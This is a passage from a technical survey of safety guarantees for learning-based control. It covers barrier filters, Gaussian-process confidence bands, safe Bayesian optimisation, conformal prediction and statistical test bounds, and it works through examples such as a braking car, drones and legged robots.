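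The optimisation must have a solution at every step. Suppose a lorry follows the car closely and a second barrier function protects the gap behind. If avoiding the wall requires braking at 6 m/s² or more, but protecting the gap limits braking to 4 m/s², no input satisfies both constraints. Kushwaha and Biron list this problem and deadlock among the open problems for barrier filters. In a deadlock, the filter finds a safe input but the system stops making progress. For example, a robot whose goal lies directly behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar and stay there, because stopping is the smallest safe change to its request to go forward. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoided steps without a solution by making the constraints on the drone's state soft. They attribute the few violations during training to this choice.

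A barrier function that doesn't account for the limits of the brakes can fail without warning. Suppose a designer takes b = d and lets the distance shrink by at most a tenth per step. At 20 m from the line and 20 m/s, coasting takes the car to 18 m, which the filter accepts. At the next step the distance must stay above 16.2 m, which would take 40 m/s² of braking, five times what the tyres can deliver. A crash was already unavoidable when the car was 20 m from the line. The choice b = d is invalid because a barrier function must have an achievable input that satisfies the filter's condition at every state in its set.

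Finally, the filter enforces only the constraint its designer specified. The quadrotor's constraint covered the floor and ceiling, while a separate on-board controller, outside the safety analysis, kept the drone from drifting sideways. The car's filter keeps it from hitting the wall but does not account for a pedestrian in the car's path.

### What filtering does to learning

Filtering can slow learning. In the free-fall test, Fisac and colleagues' agent learned from the results of its own commands, so it learned little when the filter replaced them. Filtering can also speed up learning by keeping the agent away from states where it has nothing useful to learn. Schoellig and colleagues' pole-balancing agent learned faster with a barrier filter of the kind described above than without one.

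Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured both effects in a simulated drone with twelve state variables, which had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted space. They filtered the agent's actions, penalised it for the size of each correction and started every run from a state the filter could certify. The drone broke a constraint in about 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 67 to 83 per cent without these changes. The fastest filtered agent reached 80 per cent of its final score in a seventh of the steps that the fastest unfiltered agent needed. Each filtered step took about five times as long to compute, so the saving in computing time was modest, but the number of steps would matter more on a real drone.

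The agents also came to depend on the filter. These are average scores out of a possible 250:

| Training | Score with the filter | Score with the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, an agent can propose poor actions and still score well because the filter corrects them. A larger penalty preserved the score after the filter was removed, but every policy then broke the constraints.

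Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter that stays in place need not reduce performance in the long run. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which uses the largest safe set and passes every safe action unchanged. An agent behind such a filter can carry out exactly the actions that a safe policy may take, so the best policy it can learn is as good as the best policy that never violates the constraint. The theorem does not apply to a conservative filter. If the filter assumes that a car can brake at 4 m/s² on a road that allows 8 m/s², the car will brake too early however long the agent trains.

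They also tested approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot. A filter that simulated a learned backup policy until the robot stopped allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that needed less computation and relied on a learned value function allowed some violations, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods in the comparison. The first filter had an unusual advantage because the robot was simulated, so the filter could predict its motion without modelling error.

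### Removing the filter after training

A humanoid robot has little computing power to spare for a filter, and its sensors give only a noisy estimate of the state. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore filter the agent only during simulated training and deploy the policy alone. Their filter treats the robot, or one foot, as a point whose velocity v the agent chooses. With barrier function h and gradient a = ∇h, the smallest safe change has an explicit formula:

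v_safe = v if a·v ≥ −αh, and otherwise v_safe = v + (−αh − a·v)·a/‖a‖²

Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot walks towards a pillar at 1 m/s with 0.5 m of clearance. The filter halves its approach speed and does not change any sideways motion. The reward also penalises proposals that need correcting, so that the agent learns to avoid them.

Yang and colleagues compared this combination with its parts on a simple navigation task, in 1,000 random test environments:

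| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained without any protection. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the success after removal, because the difference between 92.7 and 91.9 per cent is within sampling error for 1,000 tests. With random disturbances to the motion during training, the combination reached 91.7 per cent and the reward alone 87.6, so the filter may help more under those conditions. The filter also prevented violations during training, which the reward alone did not.

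Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk straight at them. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, including steps 30 cm high. With a policy that lacked the barrier training, it caught its feet on those steps and stumbled. They report no failure rate for these hardware tests.

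Little of the formal guarantee still applies once the filter is removed. The theorem in *CBF-RL* applies to a point that moves at exactly the filtered velocity, with an error that shrinks as the time steps get shorter. It does not cover the robot's joints and balance, or a policy running without the filter. The barrier function for obstacles measures only the distance to them, so a robot that falls over on an open floor never violates it. Without the filter, the evidence for safety is the test results. In the navigation task, the share of unsuccessful runs rose from 1 to 7.3 per cent when the filter was removed. A designer could try to verify the trained network instead, but a humanoid has far more state variables than such proofs can handle.

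### Filters for legged robots

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a model of a legged robot needs 30 to 50 state variables, far too many to solve the reachability game exactly on a grid. Their gameplay filter instead uses two neural networks that train against each other in a simulator. One learns to keep the robot safe, and the other learns to make it fail by choosing disturbances and modelling errors. At every step on the real robot, the filter simulates one match, which starts with the agent's proposed action and continues with the two networks playing against each other. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without failing, the filter allows the action.

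Using a 36-variable model, the filter ran on two kinds of four-legged robot and kept them safe under strong tugs and on terrain that the model did not include. The reasoning is that a policy that beats the worst possible adversary also beats every other. But the adversary is a trained network, and nobody has shown that it is the worst possible. If the car's adversary had learned to choose a grip of 4 m/s² on a road that may give only 2 m/s², the filter would accept speeds from which the car cannot stop.

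An earlier filter, *ISAACS* (2022), accepted an action only if it could certify the fallback run that would follow. According to Nguyen and colleagues, checking that run against every possible disturbance led to about five times as many interventions as a least restrictive filter would make. *MAGICS* (2024) instead proves that its adversarial training converges. This makes the training more dependable, but the resulting policy is still only approximately safe.

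*Winning a Won Game* (2026) also changes what the filter protects. In its tests, a four-legged robot had to jump a 25 cm gap while an adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons of force. A filter that only prevented failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. One designed to get the robot across often did so, but did not protect the landing. The new filter requires the robot to cross, land and stay safe afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often than either of the others over 1,000 simulated runs. A trained network chose the pushes in these tests too, so the success rate may be too high if the network missed stronger attacks.

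## High-probability guarantees for dynamics learned from data

The proofs and filters described so far need a formula for the dynamics, or at least a bound on its error. If the designer can assume only that the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth, they must estimate that part from measurements. A finite number of noisy measurements never determines a function exactly, so the guarantee changes from "no violation" to "no violation with probability at least 1 − δ", for a small δ that the designer chooses. The strongest guarantees of this kind apply that probability to the whole run.

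### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer starts it with a mean m, which is a best guess at the unknown function f, and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the values of f at x and x′ are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, s²·exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between the two points. Here s is the standard deviation of f at any one point before there are data, and the length scale ℓ sets how far a measurement's information carries. After measurements y at points x₁, …, xₙ with noise of standard deviation ρ, the mean and variance at any point x become

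μ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹k(x)

K is the matrix of kernel values between measured points, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and those points.

Suppose the car's deceleration limit a varies smoothly along the road. The designer guesses 7 m/s² everywhere, with s = 1.5 m/s², ℓ = 100 m and ρ = 0.5 m/s². One hard braking test gives 7.5 m/s². At that spot, the mean rises to 7.45 m/s² and the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.47 m/s². The standard deviation is still 1.23 m/s² at a point 100 m away, and 300 m away the test makes almost no difference.

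### From error bars to a guarantee

These error bars describe a function drawn at random from the Gaussian process. The road is one fixed function, and a safety proof needs bounds that hold at every point of it and after every measurement. Researchers therefore widen the error bars by a factor β until, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ(x) − β·σ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μ(x) + β·σ(x) for all x, at all times.

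This range is called a confidence band. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a bound from a 2012 doctoral thesis. When the noise level is known, it takes the form

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/ρ²) + 2·ln(1/δ))

The determinant grows slowly as data come in. The difficult term is B, an upper limit on the norm of f.

Each kernel defines a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. It contains weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ·k(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of such a sum is Σ αᵢαⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of bumps. The norm limits both the size and the steepness of f. If k(x, x) = 1, then |f(x)| is at most the norm, and the difference between f(x) and f(x′) is at most the norm times √(2 − 2k(x, x′)). With the squared exponential kernel, a function that changes by 1 over 1.2 length scales can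 have a norm of about 1, but one that changes by 1 over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the bound on differences to relax the usual assumptions about noise, though it still requires a known norm.

The band is valid if f belongs to the kernel's family, its norm is at most B, and the noise has tails no heavier than the noise model allows. For the car, measure deviations from 7 m/s² in units of 1.5 m/s² and let B = 2. The deceleration limit is then within 3 m/s² of 7 everywhere, so it is known to be at least 4 m/s² before any tests. With δ at 1 per cent, eight tests at nearly the same spot, averaging 7.5 m/s², give β ≈ 5.7 and σ ≈ 0.18 m/s². This raises the lower edge of the band there to 6.5 m/s². The lower edge is 6.2 m/s² at a point 10 m away, 4.8 at 30 m, and still 4 at 50 m. Once tests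 along the whole approach have raised the lower edge to 6.5 m/s² everywhere, the distance the car needs to stop from 20 m/s falls from 50 m to about 31 m.

### Exploring by enlarging the safe set

The car has to collect those tests without risking a crash. Most methods use the same loop:

1. Compute the band from the data so far.
2. Find the actions that are safe for every function inside the band.
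3. Take the one whose outcome is most uncertain, and measure what happens.
4. Update the band, which enlarges the set of safe actions, and repeat.

On its first run, the car relies on a deceleration of 4 m/s² and brakes 50 m from the line. If the road allows 7.5 m/s², the car stops 23 m short. It can then roll forward at 5 m/s, which lets it stop within 3.1 m even at 4 m/s², and test the brakes again every few metres until it is close to the line. On later runs, it can brake closer to the line because the lower edge of the band has risen.

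If the band contains the true function, every action in the loop is safe, however many steps the run has. Safety can fail only if the band does not contain the function, which has probability at most δ. The designer therefore does not need to divide δ among the steps, as a union bound over the steps would require.

The loop also needs a safe starting point, because it can't guarantee safety without some prior knowledge. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves for one class of systems that no policy can guarantee zero violations from a single sample when the uncontrolled part of the motion is unknown. The loop also can't reach safe conditions if it would have to pass through unsafe ones to get there. For example, if a rotor shakes itself apart between 1,000 and 1,200 revolutions per minute, a learner that starts at 500 will never find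 out that 1,500 is safe.

### The pendulum experiment of 2017

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues applied this loop to reinforcement learning in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They write the next state as h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known model and g is its unknown error. Their safe set is a region of attraction, which they certify with a Lyapunov function v that they assume is given.

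The band for the dynamics gives an upper bound on v at the next state. If this bound is below the current value of v everywhere in a region {v ≤ c}, the region is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues check the region on a grid, and to cover the states between grid points, they require v to fall at each point by more than a Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing. With a constant of 5 and a spacing of 0.01, for example, v has to fall by more than 0.05.

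Their theorem assumes Lipschitz dynamics and policies, a known bound on the norm of g, and an initial policy that is safe in some small region. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies is safe, and no experiment takes the system out of the certified region. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm also explores at least as far as a learner that already knew, to within a chosen accuracy, how v changes within the safe set. The exploration guarantee also assumes that the learner can steer the system to any state it selects for measurement.

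Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. Its motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle, and the known model had too low a mass and left out friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements a small neural network controlled it much better than the initial policy did. The certified region had grown but still lay inside the true one.

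In the experiment, though, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theorem's β with a fixed value of 2 because they considered the theoretical band too conservative. They say that the band then holds with high probability for each state separately instead of for all states together, which is a much weaker guarantee for a whole run. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables, as in reachability analysis. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead computed confidence regions along a planned path and required the plan to end in a safe set. They tested this on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole.

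### Learning during a single uninterrupted run

Many exploration methods return the system to a starting state between experiments, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on the road. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no resets. A learner that does not know the dynamics also cannot be sure of reaching the state it needs to measure, a steering problem that the 2017 theorem leaves out and this paper addresses.

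Their planner looks for a policy that is safe for every model in the band and ends in a known safe set. For at least one of those models, the policy must also pass through a state where the band is wide. If the system reaches that state, the learner gets the intended measurement. If it doesn't, that model must have been wrong at some point along the way, and the learner has measurements from that point. For the car, this means planning a braking test at a particular spot and learning something about the grip even if the car stops before that spot.

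The main theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each component of the dynamics belongs to the kernel's family, and the designer knows a bound on its norm.
- The dynamics, the policies, the reward and the width of the band are Lipschitz.
- The system starts in a known safe set. A known policy keeps it there for every model in the band, and the controller can steer it between any two states in the set within a fixed time.
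- The product of β² and the information that measurements can provide grows more slowly than the number of updates. Common kernels satisfy this on a bounded domain.

The noise must also be bounded, and the controller must measure the full state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then never violates a constraint, and exploration ends after a finite number of updates. By then the learner can certify essentially every policy that is safe by a margin ε and connected to the policies it started with. This margin has a lower limit proportional to the noise.

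A second theorem covers Prajapat and colleagues' full algorithm, SageDynX, which explores only where exploring could improve the reward. The theorem guarantees that, over a fixed planning horizon, the reward is within a constant times ε of that of the best policy with that margin. This guarantee requires a fifth assumption, that the designer already knows the dynamics accurately inside the safe set.

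Such guarantees can require very large amounts of data. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential, this number grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(2 + n/ν), where n is the number of state variables and ν measures smoothness. With six state variables and ν = 2.5, halving ε multiplies the lower bound by about 21. Their upper bound also grows exponentially with the planning horizon if the dynamics can amplify small differences.

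The experiments simulated a drone with six state variables, which followed a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a racing car with four state variables. Over ten random seeds for each, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored first and optimised afterwards. It computed a control sequence for the car in about 32 milliseconds. It planned with a finite number of functions drawn from the Gaussian process, because checking every function in the band would be impossible.

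*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise assumes a known norm bound and at least one policy that the designer can certify at the start.

### Random disturbances in continuous time

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) makes the broadest claim of this group. It covers continuous-time systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulence, and assumes no formula for the motion or the disturbances. The method learns the probability distribution of the state at each time for each control in a family with finitely many parameters. It uses this distribution to estimate the probability that the state is safe, and tries a new control only if the lower confidence bound on that probability is at least 1 − ε.

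Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume more than the mild smoothness and known set of safe controls mentioned in their abstract. The designer must know at least one safe control and at least one that brings the system, with high probability, to a region from which it can be reset. The state's probability density must vary smoothly with the control, the time and the state, and the required smoothness increases with the number of variables. The band also depends on bounds on the norms of the safety and reset functions. They call knowledge of these bounds a reasonable minimal assumption and suggest overestimating them when in doubt. They leave abrupt dynamics and sudden jumps for later work, so their guarantees don't cover contact and switching systems.

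The safety requirement applies to each moment separately. As with a per-step guarantee, a high probability of safety at each moment does not ensure a high probability of safety over the whole run.

For a sufficiently smooth system, the theorem guarantees accurate estimates if each control is run on the order of N³ times, where N is the number of iterations. For 1,000 iterations, that is about a billion runs per control. The experiment had 1,000 iterations and estimated the safety probabilities from 200 simulated paths. It tested one system, a point moving in a square, with a two-parameter control and random disturbances that were strongest in one area. Brogat-Motte and colleagues used heuristics to set the parameters that govern safe exploration.

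Stricter thresholds kept the exploration in a smaller region, as intended, but the model then knew little about other controls:

| Allowed probability of being unsafe (ε) | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

The three constrained models predicted poorly over the whole range of controls, since predicting a probability of 0.5 for every control would give an error of at most 0.25. They probably err mostly by underestimating safety, because the method predicts a safety of zero far from any data. The model trained with ε = 0.1 predicted the motion well for the three safe controls on which Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested it.

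### Nobody can read the norm off the data

All these guarantees depend on B, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive a useful value for it from realistic engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how fast a quantity can change or how noisy a sensor is, but none of the many exact mathematical descriptions of the norm provides a way to turn that kind of knowledge into a number.

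A finite data set gives a lower limit on the norm of f, which is the norm of the smoothest function in the kernel's family that passes through all the points. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data alone give no upper limit in general. Suppose the car has tested its brakes every 10 m and measured 7.5 m/s² each time. These results fit uniform grip, but they also fit a patch of oil between two of the tests where the limit drops to 4 m/s² within 2 m. In the units used above, a drop that steep needs a norm of at least 117, and the designer assumed 2.

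Researchers have usually avoided the question by choosing β directly. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that set it to 2, 3 or 4, and they know of no earlier implementation that used a theoretically valid value. The valid β is always larger than B, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a β above 10. For the car, β = 2 would put the lower edge of the band at 6.5 m/s² after one braking test instead of eight.

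To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere in 27 per cent of cases on average, with very large differences between functions. They then ran SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm from 2015 for Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose the next setting to try. SafeOpt tunes the settings of a controller by the same loop of safe exploration. Each run had 20 trials, with 10,000 runs for each of 100 functions, and the target was at most 1 per cent unsafe runs:

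| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never began exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, their own method | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

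With B too low, the average meets the 1 per cent target, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and more than an eighth of the runs on the worst function were unsafe. Setting B to 20, twice the correct value, follows the advice to overestimate when in doubt. This was safe, but about two-thirds of the runs never got started. Fiedler and colleagues add that a designer without a feel for realistic values cannot tell which guess is cautious. The kernel's length scale causes similar trouble, with violations when they made it four times too long.

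A fixed β has worked well on real robots, and a designer can adjust it by trial and error if an occasional crash is tolerable. But the theorems are meant for cases where no crash is acceptable, so the designer cannot use trial runs to find the right value. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on a norm bound. The problem was still open in September 2026, when *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) described the bounds as often conservative and dependent on the norm, the kernel and its settings.

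### A limit on slope instead of a norm

LoSBO, the method in the last row, keeps the Gaussian process for choosing informative trials but does not use it to decide what is safe. The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L for the function being tuned and a limit E on the measurement error. If a trial at setting x gave the value y, and safety requires a value of at least h, then a new setting x′ is safe whenever

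y − E − L·|x′ − x| ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the value at x′ can be lower than the value at x by at most L times the distance between them. The guarantee does not depend on δ or β, so it holds in the worst case under its assumptions. A poor choice of β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

For the car, the setting is the distance from the line at which it starts to brake from 20 m/s. The value is the distance left when it stops, which must be at least zero. On a uniform road, braking 1 m later leaves 1 m less. The designer sets L = 1.5 to allow for some variation, and sets E to 0.5 m. On a dry road, a first trial at 60 m leaves 35 m, so the car may next brake (35 − 0.5)/1.5 = 23 m later, at 37 m. That leaves 12 m, and the next two trials are at 29.3 m and 26.8 m. The braking point approaches 25.5 m, close to the best possible 25 m.

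If ice covers the last 10 m, the first two trials go the same way, because the car stops before it reaches the ice. In the third trial, the car reaches the ice at 9.5 m/s and crosses the line at about 8.4 m/s. The distance left falls much faster than 1.5 m per metre at that point, so the assumption was false. This could not have been detected from the first two trials.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) makes the general objection that the Lipschitz constant L is also unknown, and that estimating it is about as difficult as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reply that engineers can at least interpret a limit on slope and relate it to what they know about a machine. They agree that estimating L from data does not solve the problem when every measurement must already be safe. In their experiments they calculated L from the true function and added 10 per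 cent, which a designer who does not know the function cannot do. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores far enough. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it does not in some unusual cases, although they found none in their tests.

*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from the data collected during exploration, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* adds a safety proof for the resulting algorithm. Finite data alone cannot bound the norm from above, so any such proof has to assume something more about the function.

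Wenzel and colleagues state that extra assumption explicitly, taking f to be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They measure f on finer and finer grids. The norm of the smoothest function through the data then approaches the true norm at a predictable rate, so they can extrapolate. For example, if the squared norm is 3, then 3.5, then 3.75 as the grid spacing halves, the limit is 4 and the norm is 2. The method needs noise-free measurements at points that are all safe to visit. This suits a designer who is approximating a slow planning controller on a computer, but a car on an unfamiliar road has noisy measurements and can't safely visit every point. Without a defensible value for B or L, the car's designer can still count failures in test runs, which requires no smoothness assumption.

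## Statistical guarantees from test runs of a black-box system

Counting the crashes in many test runs gives a bound on the failure rate that holds for any dynamics and any fixed controller, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. The bound is valid only if the test runs are independent and take place under the same conditions as later use.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the car crashes on a fraction p of runs. The probability that N independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)^N. For p = 1 per cent and N = 300, that is 4.9 per cent. A designer who sees 300 clean stops can therefore rule out failure rates of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, because any such rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives the general limit:

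p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N

About 3,000 stops without a crash show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If k of the N runs fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5 per cent. One crash in 300 runs raises the limit from 1 to 1.6 per cent. The car would then need 473 runs in total, with no further crash, to bring the limit back below 1 per cent.

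The failure rate is a property of the car, and the confidence level is how likely the test is to give a correct upper limit on that rate. If many teams ran such tests at 95 per cent confidence, at most 5 per cent of them would get a limit below the true rate. The limit rises slowly as the required confidence increases. With no failures in N runs, it is 4.6/N at 99 per cent confidence and 37/N if the chance of a misleading test is to be 10⁻¹⁶. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower, at the same confidence, takes ten times as many runs.

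That makes testing impractical for the failure rates that aviation requires. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the general objective is for all of an aircraft's systems together to cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

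Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. Models that extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs have the same problem. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* explains that US rules instead require manufacturers to show compliance primarily by analysis. For example, if two systems fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation requires separate evidence that the failures are independent.

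Testing can support less extreme requirements. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, about 3,000 realistic test demands without a failure would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets this requirement.

Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If the car makes its 300 stops on one dry afternoon, they all share the same weather and perhaps the same road, so they provide little evidence about other days. Choosing a controller by its test results causes a different problem. Suppose a designer tests 20 controllers, each of which fails on 1 per cent of runs. The chance that at least one of them completes 300 clean runs is 63 per cent, so a designer who keeps whichever one passes has learned very little. The problem is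 worse for an agent that updates its controller after every run, because its 300 clean runs test 300 different controllers once each. To use the bound, the designer has to freeze the controller and test it on fresh runs.

### Conformal prediction

Counting crashes doesn't tell a designer how much room to leave. Conformal prediction does, by turning recorded prediction errors into a margin around the next prediction. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain it with a car and a pedestrian:

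1. Fix a predictor, for example one that assumes the pedestrian keeps walking in a straight line.
2. Record n new walks, called calibration runs. The score of each is the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any step.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, sort the scores and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the quantile.
4. Draw a tube with that radius around the next predicted path, and plan a route for the car that stays clear of it.

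With 19 calibration runs and α = 10 per cent, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.9 m. If the car must stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian, it plans to stay at least 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 m from the predicted path. When the next pedestrian's score is ranked with the 19 calibration scores, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is at most 0.9 m with probability at least 18/20, or 90 per cent.

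The argument does not depend on how people walk or on having a good predictor, although a poor predictor makes the tube wide. Because each score is the largest error of a whole walk, the 90 per cent applies to the whole walk and not to each step. The only assumption is that the 20 walks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, which is true of independent walks from the same conditions. A miss rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99 calibration runs, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of runs and the tube is infinitely wide.

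The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future pedestrians. With 19 runs, one calibration set in 20 gives a tube that contains less than about 77 per cent of future walks; with 1,000 runs, that figure is about 88 per cent. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a slightly higher rank so that they can state the confidence separately. For 1,000 runs, they take the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st, and the tube then contains at least 90 per cent of future walks with 95 per cent confidence.

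### The scenario approach and learned safe sets

In the scenario approach, the designer collects random samples of the conditions, called scenarios, and chooses the best design that works in all of them. For the stopping car, the scenarios could be 299 stops from 20 m/s on randomly chosen roads in the town. The designer chooses the distance at which to start braking, and sets it to the longest of the 299 stopping distances. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of later stops will need more room. Discarding the longest stop as an outlier lets the car brake later but raises the 1 per cent limit to 1.6 per cent.

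This designer, unlike the one who picks the best of 20 controllers, may use the same data to choose the design and to certify it, because the theorem accounts for the choice. More scenarios are needed as the number of adjustable settings grows. A convex problem with two settings needs 473 scenarios for the same 1 per cent bound.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) proves that conformal prediction with separate calibration data reduces to a scenario problem. The paper uses both methods to check the unproven safe sets learned by neural networks such as DeepReach. The check draws random states from the learned set, simulates the learned controller from each and counts the failures.

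The main example has three cars that must avoid one another, with nine state variables. Of 3,684,118 simulated runs, 731 failed, so with 90 per cent confidence, at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe. Reducing the chance of a misleading sample from 10 per cent to 10⁻¹⁶ lowers this figure only to 99.974 per cent. An earlier method accepted only sets with no failures in the sample. It certified 99.999 per cent safety, but for a smaller set, with a volume of 0.56 instead of 0.81.

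The result depends on how good the learned set is. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not certify any part of the original set at 99.99 per cent. After retraining the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, they could certify a set with a volume of 0.19.

These percentages are shares of the learned set under the distribution that Lin and Bansal sampled from, and a controller in use does not visit states in those proportions. An agent rewarded for speed, for instance, may spend much of its time near the edge of the set, where a small error in the network is enough to make an unsafe state look safe. The simulations also included no disturbances, and their results apply to real cars only as far as the simulator is accurate.

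### Certifying a controller that sees only images

A safe set is a set of states, but a controller that receives only camera images does not observe the state directly. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to learn a substitute for the state. One network compresses each image into 5 or 12 numbers. These numbers and their change since the previous image form a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

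Conformal prediction then bounds the error of each prediction, and a tube-based planner computes how far the errors can accumulate over its plan. To express the obstacle in latent states, a third network learns to recognise images that violate the constraint, and a second conformal step sets its threshold so that it misses few of them. The planner must also keep its tube inside the region where most of the calibration data lie.

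The theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube for a whole plan with at least a chosen probability. It divides the permitted failure probability equally among the steps, using the union bound. Nath and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with 35 trials per task:

| Task | Recorded transitions for calibration | Permitted miss rate | Safe trials | Safe trials without tubes |
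|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, one range of angles forbidden | 200,000 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm moving a cube, gripper to stay below 9 cm | 98,800 | 10% | 94% | 31% |
| Two arms moving a rope over an obstacle | 80,000 | 40% | 100% | 69% |

The tubes clearly helped with the cube and the rope. One of the other methods compared, a filter based on a learned reachability function, kept none of the cube trials safe and only 37 per cent of the rope trials. But 35 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 8 per cent, and two failures in 35, as with the cube, only show that it is below about 17 per cent.

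The theorem covers less than a full task, because the plans were 5 or 10 steps long and recorded runs of the arm and the cube lasted up to 100 steps. For the rope, the permitted miss rate was 40 per cent, so the tubes need to contain the latent state in only 60 per cent of cases. The perfect record in the rope trials is evidence about the whole system in those trials, and is much better than the theorem guarantees.

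The weakest point is the assumption that prediction errors in use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues took the calibration data from the same expert runs used to train the networks. Images a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so errors on such data may be smaller than errors on new runs, and 80,000 transitions contain far fewer than 80,000 independent samples. The added constraints also make the safe planner behave differently from the experts, as intended. Keeping the tube near the calibration data reduces this mismatch but does not make the data exchangeable. A real pair of robot arms moved a rope using camera images, but with a version of the planner without safety constraints.

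### Estimating the long-run failure rate

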